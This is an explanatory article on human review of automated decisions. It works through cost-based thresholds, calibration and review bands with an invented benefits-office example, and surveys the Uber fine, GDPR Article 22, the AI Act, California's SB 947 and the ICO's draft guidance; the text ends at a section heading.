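# Human review of automated decisions: who decides, who can override, and who sets the threshold

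## How automated decisions work and where a person can intervene

Human review of automated decisions means giving people a part in decisions that software would otherwise make alone. Banks use software to refuse loans, online platforms use it to suspend accounts, and employers use it to screen job applications. More recently, people have begun to let software agents buy, book and send things on their behalf. In each case the software produces an automated decision, which is an outcome for a person or an action in the world that takes effect unless someone changes it. Even a fixed rule that stops a payment whenever a form is missing counts. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines automated decisions just as broadly.

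People disagree about at what stage a person should review an automated decision, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how software gets from data to a decision.

### From a score to a decision

Many systems begin by reducing a case to a score, a number that usually estimates the probability of something the organisation does not yet know, such as whether a borrower will default or a card payment is fraudulent. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Turning a prediction into a decision also requires a threshold (or decision boundary), the score at which the system's answer changes, for example from pay to refuse.

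Unless the score predicts perfectly, the system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that the system flags although nothing is wrong with it, and a false negative is a bad case that it lets through. When the aim is to find fraud or default, the "positive" class is usually the unwelcome one, a convention that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook chapter *Classification*, call a frequent source of confusion. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, lowering it does the reverse, and no setting eliminates both.

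### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year. Some are invalid, perhaps because the claimant earns too much, and the office's software gives each claim a score, which is the probability that it is invalid. The example uses only five scores to keep the arithmetic short. A wrongful refusal (a false positive) leaves a household without money it has a right to, and counts as 4 units of harm. A wrongful payment (a false negative) loses public money and counts as 1, while a correct decision counts as 0. The ratio of 4 to 1 is a value judgement that cannot come from the software.

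For a claim with score p, refusal is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 4(1 − p). Payment is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p. Refusal is the cheaper choice when 4(1 − p) < p, which rearranges to p > 4/5. The general form is

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

and for the office that gives 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The principle behind it, to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost, comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*; the short formula appears in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020). Applied to a year's claims, it has these results:

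| Score | Claims | Valid | Invalid | Decision | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70,000 | 68,600 | 1,400 | pay | 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 0.20 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | pay | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.50 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | pay | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.85 | 4,000 | 600 | 3,400 | refuse | 600 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 0.97 | 3,000 | 90 | 2,910 | refuse | 90 | 0 | 360 |
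| Total | 100,000 | 85,290 | 14,710 | | 690 | 8,400 | 11,160 |

The office refuses 7,000 claims, and about one refusal in ten is wrong. It also pays 8,400 of the 14,710 invalid claims, more than half, which follows from the 4-to-1 ratio. Moving the threshold from 0.8 in either direction raises the total. At 0.9 the office would also pay the claims at 0.85, and the total would rise to 12,160. At 0.4 it would refuse the claims at 0.50, and the total would rise to 23,160. The office would make 9,090 errors at either 0.4 or 0.8, so both settings are 90.9% accurate, but the total at 0.4 is more than twice as high.

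The office pays claims even when they are as likely as not to be invalid. With other costs, the same rule can lead to the opposite result, as in Elkan's example of a card company that refuses a large transaction although it is probably legitimate. He assumes that refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the company $20, refusing an honest one loses it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. On those figures, the company should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, and a $100 purchase once it passes about 15%. The right threshold can therefore differ from case to case. The office's flat cost of 4 is a simplification, because a refusal presumably hurts a family behind on its rent more than a claimant with savings.

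Elkan also warns that such costs can mislead when added up. A widely used German credit dataset assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good borrower and 5 to lending to a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank's cash the same whichever kind of borrower it was. This error doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on the difference in cost between the two decisions, but it distorts comparisons of totals across different sets of customers. Likewise, the office's 11,160 measures how far it is from an office that never errs, so the figure can be used to compare policies on the same 100,000 claims but not to estimate the office's budget.

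### Calibration

The arithmetic above works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of claims with a score of 0.8 turn out to be invalid, and likewise for other scores. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every score r, where R is the score and Y = 1 means that the claim is invalid. A score that only ranks claims from less to more suspicious is not enough. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, makes this point about the cost-based threshold.

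Suppose only 70% of the office's claims scored at 0.85 were invalid. The software would still refuse all 4,000, 1,200 of them wrongly, at a cost of 4,800, when paying them all would have cost 2,800. Scores are often inaccurate in this way. Elkan observes that naive Bayes, a simple and popular statistical classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. An organisation with such scores can correct them, or it can skip the formula, test candidate thresholds on past cases with known outcomes, and keep the one with the lowest cost.

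*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that calibrated scores let an organisation adjust to a new view of costs without rebuilding the model. If the office decided that a wrongful refusal costs 9 units, it would move the threshold to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and start paying claims that score 0.85. This ease of adjustment is one reason it matters who controls the threshold.

But calibration is a property of groups, and *Classification* cautions against reading a score as one individual's probability. Scores can also be calibrated for a whole group but not for a subgroup within it. Suppose half of the claims scored 0.85 come from seasonal workers, and 72% of those are invalid, compared with 98% of the rest. The average is still 85%, so a check of overall calibration would not detect the difference. Yet for a seasonal worker's claim, the expected cost is 1.12 for refusal and 0.72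 for payment, so the office should pay, but somebody would have to look at more than the score to find this out.

### Where a person can stand

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between oversight while a system is being designed, while it is running, and when it is inspected afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) makes a similar division and considers the running stage the most important, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Dividing the process by task is more useful for deciding who does which job, and it gives five places where a person can intervene.

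A clerk can decide every case, or only the serious ones, using the score as advice. In the benefits office, that means deciding 100,000 files a year, or 7,000 if only proposed refusals count as serious.

The software can decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a clerk, which is called deferral. The range of scores that goes to a person is the review band, and the 8,000 claims at 0.50 are the obvious candidates for it. Deferral has to be built into the system. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with the declared income. It should alert an operator and hand over the case, but without an explicit mechanism for this, it may keep processing the case itself.

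The organisation can also wait for contestation, a challenge by the person affected that obliges it to look at the decision again. Some of the 690 claimants whom the office wrongly refused would complain, but so would some of the 6,310 whom it rightly refused. Hardly any of the 8,400 wrongful payments would be reviewed this way, because few people challenge a decision to pay them.

Other people oversee the system as a whole. An auditor checks a sample of decisions to learn how well it performs, and a rule-setter decides how serious each kind of error is and sets the threshold accordingly. The same person may do both.

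Lastly, a person can remain on call, leave the system to act, and interrupt it only when something looks badly wrong.

Organisations can combine these forms of intervention. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes overrides (a person replacing the system's output with a different decision), accessible appeals, sampled logs and the authority to "stop the line" (halt the entire system) without fear of reprisal. It suggests sampling, for instance, 10% of decisions, including both positive and negative outcomes. Including both matters for the benefits office, where an audit of refusals alone would miss 8,400 of 9,090 errors. The checklist also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should be fixed before it goes into use.

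### Levels of automation

The idea that automation comes in degrees goes back to work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated vehicles with mechanical arms and asked how much of the operator's work a computer could take over. Their ten-level scale starts with the person doing the job unaided. A little higher, the computer lists options or suggests one. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion once the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, and at level seven it acts first and reports afterwards. At level ten, the computer acts alone, and the person may never hear of it.

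Autonomy here means the range of decisions a system may carry out without a person's prior approval. An organisation can grant different amounts of autonomy for different outcomes. For example, the benefits office might run refusals at level five and payments at level seven.

A single number for a system's level of automation doesn't show how that level varies between stages of a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) identifies four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. An office could fetch payroll records and compute scores with no human help, leave the choice of action to a clerk, and then send the letter automatically. The paper recommends that designers judge such an arrangement first by its effects on the person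 involved, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

Researchers now apply similar scales to AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists a human "in the loop", who approves each action, a human "off the loop", who learns of it afterwards, and a human "out of the loop" altogether. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only monitor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts those levels, with stricter controls as autonomy rises. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also claims that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can therefore require a clerk's approval for the decisions of a very accurate scoring system, or let a poor one act without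 approval.

### The trade-off between control and autonomy

More human control takes more time and money. If a clerk needed ten minutes for each file, the office's claims would take about 16,700 hours a year, and the valid claimants, 85% of the queue, would have to wait for their money. Shortening the reviews also causes problems. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, under 15 seconds each. Participants often checked the answers one by one, and found that approach ineffective and frustrating.

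Review can also make the outcome worse. The office loses 1,400 units by paying all 70,000 claims at 0.02 unread. Suppose a clerk read them, caught every invalid one, and wrongly refused one valid claim in a hundred. The clerk would make 686 errors, compared with the software's 1,400, but all would be wrongful refusals, losing the office 2,744 units. Real clerks also miss some invalid claims, and they may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly, in which case the delay has no benefit.

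When a system has more autonomy, its errors can take effect before anyone has seen them. In a crackdown on fraud, HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped families' child benefit because data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) puts the number of families at 23,000. It also reports that the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that HMRC had removed a check against payroll records because it lacked experienced staff. That check could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026), the auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions.

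Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating automation and human control as two separate dimensions, with high levels of both as the goal. He blames the ten-level scale for the assumption that one must give up control to gain automation, since it puts both on a single line. He seems to be right about control over the system as a whole, because the office can automate all 100,000 decisions and still have a manager who can move the threshold or halt refusals within minutes. The ten-level scale fits control over a particular claim better, because a person either reads the seasonal worker's file before the refusal goes out or doesn't.

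## The case for a person deciding every serious case

People who hold this view want a clerk to read the seasonal worker's file before the refusal goes out, and to do the same for every other decision that could seriously harm someone. The software can still collect the records and compute the score, but it can't refuse anybody. If the benefits office counts only refusals as serious, clerks spend about 1,170 hours a year reading files instead of 16,700, and the people whose claims the office pays don't have to wait.

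Regulators, unions and human rights groups have all argued for something like having a person decide every serious case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber for blocking drivers automatically. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). A month later, California's governor signed a law on automated dismissals sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, gave "human control over this technology" as one of the aims.

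### What a person adds

A score reflects only the data the system holds, but a person can find out more. In the earlier example, seasonal workers account for 560 of the 600 wrongful refusals at a score of 0.85. A clerk who knows that a fruit picker may earn most of a year's income in ten weeks could see from her payslips why the software classed her as over the limit. The office should add seasonal work to the model's data. But another claimant will write that the large deposit in his account was a loan from his sister, and no designer can list every such explanation in advance.

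Reviewing only refusals also limits the damage a poor clerk can do. A clerk who leaves a wrongful refusal in place does no worse than the software alone. The only new mistake she can make is to pay an invalid claim, which costs 1 unit, whereas each wrongful refusal she corrects saves 4. If the clerks caught just half of the 690 wrongful refusals, they would save 1,380 units. They could then wrongly pay 1,380 of the 6,310 people whom the software rightly refused, more than one in five, before the review did more harm than good. Perfect clerks would cut the office's total cost from 11,160 units to 8,400, and the remaining cost would all come from wrongful payments, which nobody reviews. These figures leave out the clerks' wages, and only experiments can show whether real reviewers do even this well.

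Supporters also want a person to be responsible. A claimant can ask a clerk for her reasons, and if they are bad, a manager can retrain her or move her to other work. The organisation, however, remains responsible for its decisions with or without a clerk. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes that position on AI agents that run advertising campaigns. The clerk's contribution is that she can explain a particular refusal, provided she had a real choice. If she had none, her name on the letter only gives the claimant someone to blame for a decision she didn't make.

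One argument for this view doesn't depend on accuracy. Of the 7,000 people whom the office refuses, 6,310 have no valid claim, and a review will not get them any money. The argument is that the office still owes it to them to have another person consider their case before the state turns them down. Many people seem to want this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. The survey figure doesn't measure how much delay or error those people would accept in exchange for a human decision. A review also does little to meet the obligation if a clerk only skims the claimant's file for thirty seconds.

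### The Uber case

The dispute over Uber's drivers began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, brought a collective complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Ligue acted for 171 drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, had helped the drivers seek data about the algorithms that affected their work. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch regulator, the AP, took over the investigation. Before it turned to the automated decisions, the AP had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal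 data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

The decisions were made between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings, and suspended a driver's account when it flagged possible fraud. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the grounds for suspicion included taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and the AP reported that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

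The AP found what the CNIL describes as a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. It fined the company €824,990,000, which PPC Land puts at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The only larger fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The EDPB says Uber has since stopped the violations.

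Uber disputes both the findings and the amount. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it said few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe whom it deactivated over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out drivers Uber suspended temporarily. The AP has not published a total.

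The two sides contradict each other on permanent deactivation, and the courts will have to establish what happened. Uber mainly defends the temporary suspensions by saying they were short, which amounts to arguing that they weren't serious. A platform does have a reason to act fast, since a driver who is cheating customers will continue until someone stops him. The AP responds that a driver's income stops as soon as the account is suspended. A few days without pay may be trivial for some drivers but cause others to miss rent. Some of the suspicions would also have been easy to check. For example, a driver who took a detour because of a closed road could have said so in one message.

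Uber has appealed, and the EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that no court had made a final decision. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

### What the law requires

Uber might have had a different result in another place or a later year, because the main laws differ on when a person has to take part in a decision.

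| Law | Applies from | Must a person take part before a serious decision takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | May 2018 | Yes, unless an exception for contracts, legislation or consent applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Usually not, but the affected person can obtain human intervention |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Somebody must be able to oversee and override the system |
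| SB 947 (California) | 1 July 2027 | Yes, for disciplining or dismissing employees |

Article 22, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Each exception requires safeguards for the person's interests, which for contracts and consent include the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Although the article is phrased as a right, the AP enforced it against Uber as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if no one has asked for human intervention.

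An organisation does not necessarily avoid Article 22 by having one company compute a score and another act on it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a bank loan on the basis of her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, since the agency would not have made a decision and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't computed. By the same logic, if the benefits office bought its scores from a contractor and its clerks refused nearly everyone above 0.8, the contractor would be making decisions under Article 22.

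National authorities continue to apply the article to scoring. PPC Land lists an Austrian ruling of September 2025 against automated credit indicators, and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

The European Commission proposed loosening the rule in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that they may do so even where a person could have made the decision. This would matter most for the contract exception. Under the present wording, a bank has to argue that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, which is difficult if a loan officer could do the same job.

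The change may not survive. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed the fact that it appeared to be gone from the first compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was spoiling the reform by cutting the legal text and lengthening the explanatory preamble, which gave more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments by the count of GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a tracking site. Until they reach an agreement, the present Article 22 applies.

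Britain has already moved away from requiring a person to decide every serious case. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Articles 22A to 22D of the British version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) now let an organisation automate a serious decision if it informs the person, lets them make representations, and enables them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. A British benefits office could therefore refuse all 7,000 claims without a clerk, although not so easily if it was deciding disability claims from medical records. Supporters of prior review lose most of what they want, because the clerk sees a file only after the refusal,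 and only if the claimant asks.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The high-risk list includes systems used to assess eligibility for public benefits, score credit, or dismiss workers. But an office could comply with Article 14 and still send out most refusals without anyone reading them. The article generally requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must do so.

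These duties were originally to apply from August 2026. In June, the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act that postponed them, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval.

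### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947 is closer to what supporters of prior review want, at least for employees. Under the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on such a system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the system's output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee receives written notice that a human reviewed the decision, and can request a description of their own data that the system used. In a legal dispute, if the other side shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it complied or that it did not primarily rely on the system.

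The weak point is what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may consult personnel files, peer reviews or witnesses, all of which could provide facts the system never had, but the statute also accepts the data that went into the output. A manager could apparently confirm a low productivity score by looking at the same productivity figures. An earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature, which would have ruled this out.

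Legislators narrowed the bill in other ways. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they changed "worker" to "employee", removed the word "deactivation" from the main rules, and took away workers' right to sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are now responsible for enforcement. The bill still defines employing someone broadly, but it is doubtful whether it would help a driver whose app account is deactivated. The penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 126 people might pay $63,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation.

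The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even this version of the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a predecessor in 2025, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

### Which decisions are serious

The benefits office has so far treated refusals as serious and payments as harmless. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, however, counts both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with a legal effect. On that reading, all 100,000 of the office's decisions are significant, and requiring prior human review for every significant decision would bring back the 16,700 hours of work. Britain's separate rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), refer instead to an "adverse" legal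 effect. A similar limit would suit the office better, because few claimants need protection from an approval.

When a decision has no legal effect, the ICO looks at how much it changes someone's finances, work, health, housing or choices. An automatic refusal of credit counts as serious, and a film recommendation normally doesn't. The same kind of decision can be serious for one person and minor for another, as with the drivers who lost a few days' income. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart.

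The ICO also excludes some automatic outcomes. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to take and its software turns the others away, the software is only applying the shop's decision. The EDPS's broader definition would include the rejected card. The benefits office couldn't use the ICO's exclusion by arguing that its staff chose the threshold of 0.8, because the score compared with that threshold is the software's evaluation of the claimant.

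### What counts as meaningful human involvement

A decision escapes the rules on automated decisions if a person really took part in it, so a great deal depends on what "really" means. The UK statute uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" without defining it, beyond an instruction to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can settle by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do and don't qualify. Until they do, the fullest account is the ICO's draft guide, which expects the person to meet five conditions:

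- They review the decision at a point when the review can still change what happens.
- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these conditions in every case. If the office's clerks checked a random 10% of refusals, they would read 700 files, and the other 6,300 decisions would remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In the guide's examples, a manager who examines attendance data before issuing a warning for lateness is meaningfully involved. Bank staff are not meaningfully involved if the bank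 sets credit limits automatically and they look at a case only when the customer challenges it.

Other regulators focus mainly on the reviewer's authority. The ICO has quoted European guidance under which a reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". Under the AP's draft guidance of March 2025, as PPC Land summarises it, reviewers must also use that authority when the case calls for it. SB 947 is less demanding on this point because it doesn't specify the reviewer's training or rank, but it bars the employer from using an output that the reviewer finds wrong.

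The British tests are not yet final. The ICO published its draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final text later in the year, but on 13 November ICO staff still called it "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice will follow, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### The problem of the empty signature

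Critics of prior review object that an organisation can comply without anyone examining the case. If the software proposes a refusal and a clerk just clicks "approve", the claimant is no better off, but the office can now describe its system as "decision support".

There is good evidence that this happens. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026, and many said that the tools only supported human decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO's evidence suggested otherwise: often the tools were in effect making the decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. That finding casts doubt on figures in the ICO's own impact assessment, where 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs and only 2% report no oversight at all. The ICO also infers there,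 from the common label "decision support", that many systems retain some human involvement. But organisations choose that label themselves, and any that want to avoid the rules have an obvious reason to use it.

Defenders of prior review reply that the law already requires more than a signature. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The clerk's click would then give the office no legal protection. In the EU, the office could face the same kind of penalty as Uber, and in Britain it would have to provide all the safeguards it had hoped to avoid.

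The requirement to demonstrate a genuine assessment matters most here, because frequent agreement proves little by itself. About 90% of the office's proposed refusals are correct, so a perfect clerk would approve about 90% of them. Among claims scored 0.97, she would approve 97% of the refusals, and in a batch of 20 such files she would more often than not have no reason to change any. A clerk who approved every refusal without reading the file would then produce the same record. An inspector would need to know what each clerk looked at and why she agreed to tell them apart, which is presumably why the ICO wants organisations to record how the person took part.

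This reply makes prior review more expensive than it first looked. A clerk who has to open the payslips, read the claimant's letter and write down her reasons may need half an hour per file, so the 7,000 refusals would take 3,500 hours a year. She also needs to be free to disagree, which includes, as the ICO said in 2019, being confident that nobody will penalise her for an override. If the office pays for only ten minutes per file, she may do little more than sign the refusal.

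## The case for sending only unclear cases to people

A clerk who reads every proposed refusal spends over 40% of her time on claims scored 0.97, where the software is wrong 3% of the time. She never sees the 8,000 claims scored 0.50, which the software pays although half of them are invalid. Many researchers and operations teams think this wastes her time. They think people should review the claims the software is least able to decide, and the software should handle the rest, including refusals.

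*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, which has two thresholds. The software gives one answer when a score is below the lower threshold and the other when it is above the upper threshold. Scores in between form the review band. Muric and Minton suggest this arrangement for fraud detection, content moderation and their own work, deciding whether two records refer to the same thing.

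### The reject option

C. K. Chow worked out the basic idea in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. When a machine can't distinguish a smudged 3 from an 8, it can reject the character (leave it unclassified for someone to inspect) instead of guessing.

Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character when guessing has a higher expected penalty than rejecting. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for a rejection. If the machine's best guess is right with probability m, the expected penalty for guessing is 1 − m, so the machine should reject whenever 1 − m > t. With t = 0.1, it rejects every character for which its best guess is less than 90% likely to be right. A lower t means fewer errors but more characters for people to look at. If t is above 0.5 and there are only two possible answers, the machine should never reject, because its best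 guess is always at least 50% likely to be right.

### Two thresholds for the benefits office

The simplest form of Chow's rule gives all errors the same weight. The benefits office weights them differently, so it has to work out each end of its review band separately. Suppose the clerk is always right and each review counts as a loss of 0.3 units, which means the office would do about 13 reviews to prevent one wrongful refusal.

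For a claim with score p, the expected costs are still p for paying and 4(1 − p) for refusing. A review is cheaper than paying when p > 0.3, and cheaper than refusing when 4(1 − p) > 0.3, which rearranges to p < 0.925. The office should therefore review claims that score between 0.30 and 0.925. In general:

lower threshold = cost of a review / cost of a false negative

upper threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a false positive)

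The band contains the 8,000 claims at 0.50 and the 4,000 at 0.85. Reading these 12,000 files costs 3,600 units, and errors in the automatic decisions cost another 4,760. The total is 8,360, compared with 11,160 without review. Wrongful refusals fall from 690 to 90. If the same perfect clerk read every refusal instead, the total would be 10,500, because the 8,400 units of wrongful payments would remain and the reviews would add 2,100.

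Reviewing the band takes more time than reviewing the refusals, though, at 2,000 hours a year compared with 1,170 if each file takes ten minutes. The workload depends on how many cases fall inside the band, which Muric and Minton simulated with 10,000 cases at a time and three different spreads of scores. Software that gives mostly extreme scores needs little review to perform well. Under every spread, each additional review eventually achieved less than the one before.

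They also applied the method to scores from their company's record-matching software. They estimated that reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs would bring the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, above 0.985. But they had no correct answers for those pairs, and the estimate assumes that the software's scores are calibrated and that reviewers never err. It therefore illustrates the calculation but doesn't test whether the scores are reliable enough to justify reviewing so few pairs.

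### Clerks who make mistakes

Now suppose the clerk gets 10% of claims wrong, whether they are valid or not. A review then costs 0.3 for her time, plus a 10% chance of an error that costs 1 if the claim is invalid and 4 if it is valid:

0.3 + 0.1 × [p + 4(1 − p)] = 0.7 − 0.3p

That is less than the cost of paying when p is above about 0.54, and less than the cost of refusing when p is below about 0.89. Expected costs per claim, including the review, are as follows:

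| Score | Claims | Software decides | Perfect clerk decides | Clerk who errs 10% of the time decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.694 |
| 0.20 | 15,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.640 |
| 0.50 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.550 |
| 0.85 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.445 |
| 0.97 | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.409 |

Only the claims at 0.85 are still worth reviewing, and the office's total rises to 10,540. The office does better to let the software decide the claims at 0.50, even though the clerk is right about nine in ten of them and the software about half, because a wrongful refusal costs four times as much as a wrongful payment. By paying all 8,000 claims, the software makes 4,000 wrongful payments, which cost 4,000 units. The clerk would make only 800 errors, but 400 of those would be wrongful refusals, so her errors would cost 2,000 units and her time another 2,400.

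If the clerk errs too often, review also isn't worthwhile for any claim. The case for review is strongest at a score of 0.8, the office's original threshold, because paying and refusing both have an expected cost of 0.8 there. If the clerk errs with probability e, reviewing such a claim costs 0.3 + 1.6e, which is below 0.8 only if e is below about 31%. The office has no claims at exactly 0.8, so the error rate must be below about 21% to justify reviewing its claims at 0.85, and below 8% for those at 0.50.

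Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. If the software is right about a figure with probability q, a mistake costs L, a review costs c, and a mistake remains after review with probability r, then review pays only when

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 10% of the fields they check (r = 0.1) and each review costs 0.3 units (c = 0.3). If a misread figure would cost 4 units, review is worthwhile whenever the software's confidence is below 82.5%. If it would cost 1 unit, the cut-off drops to 60%, and if it would cost 0.3, review is never worthwhile. So an organisation that sends people everything below a single confidence level will review some fields too often and others too rarely. This result is theoretical, not experimental,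 and an organisation can apply it only if it measures its reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's.

### Learning to defer

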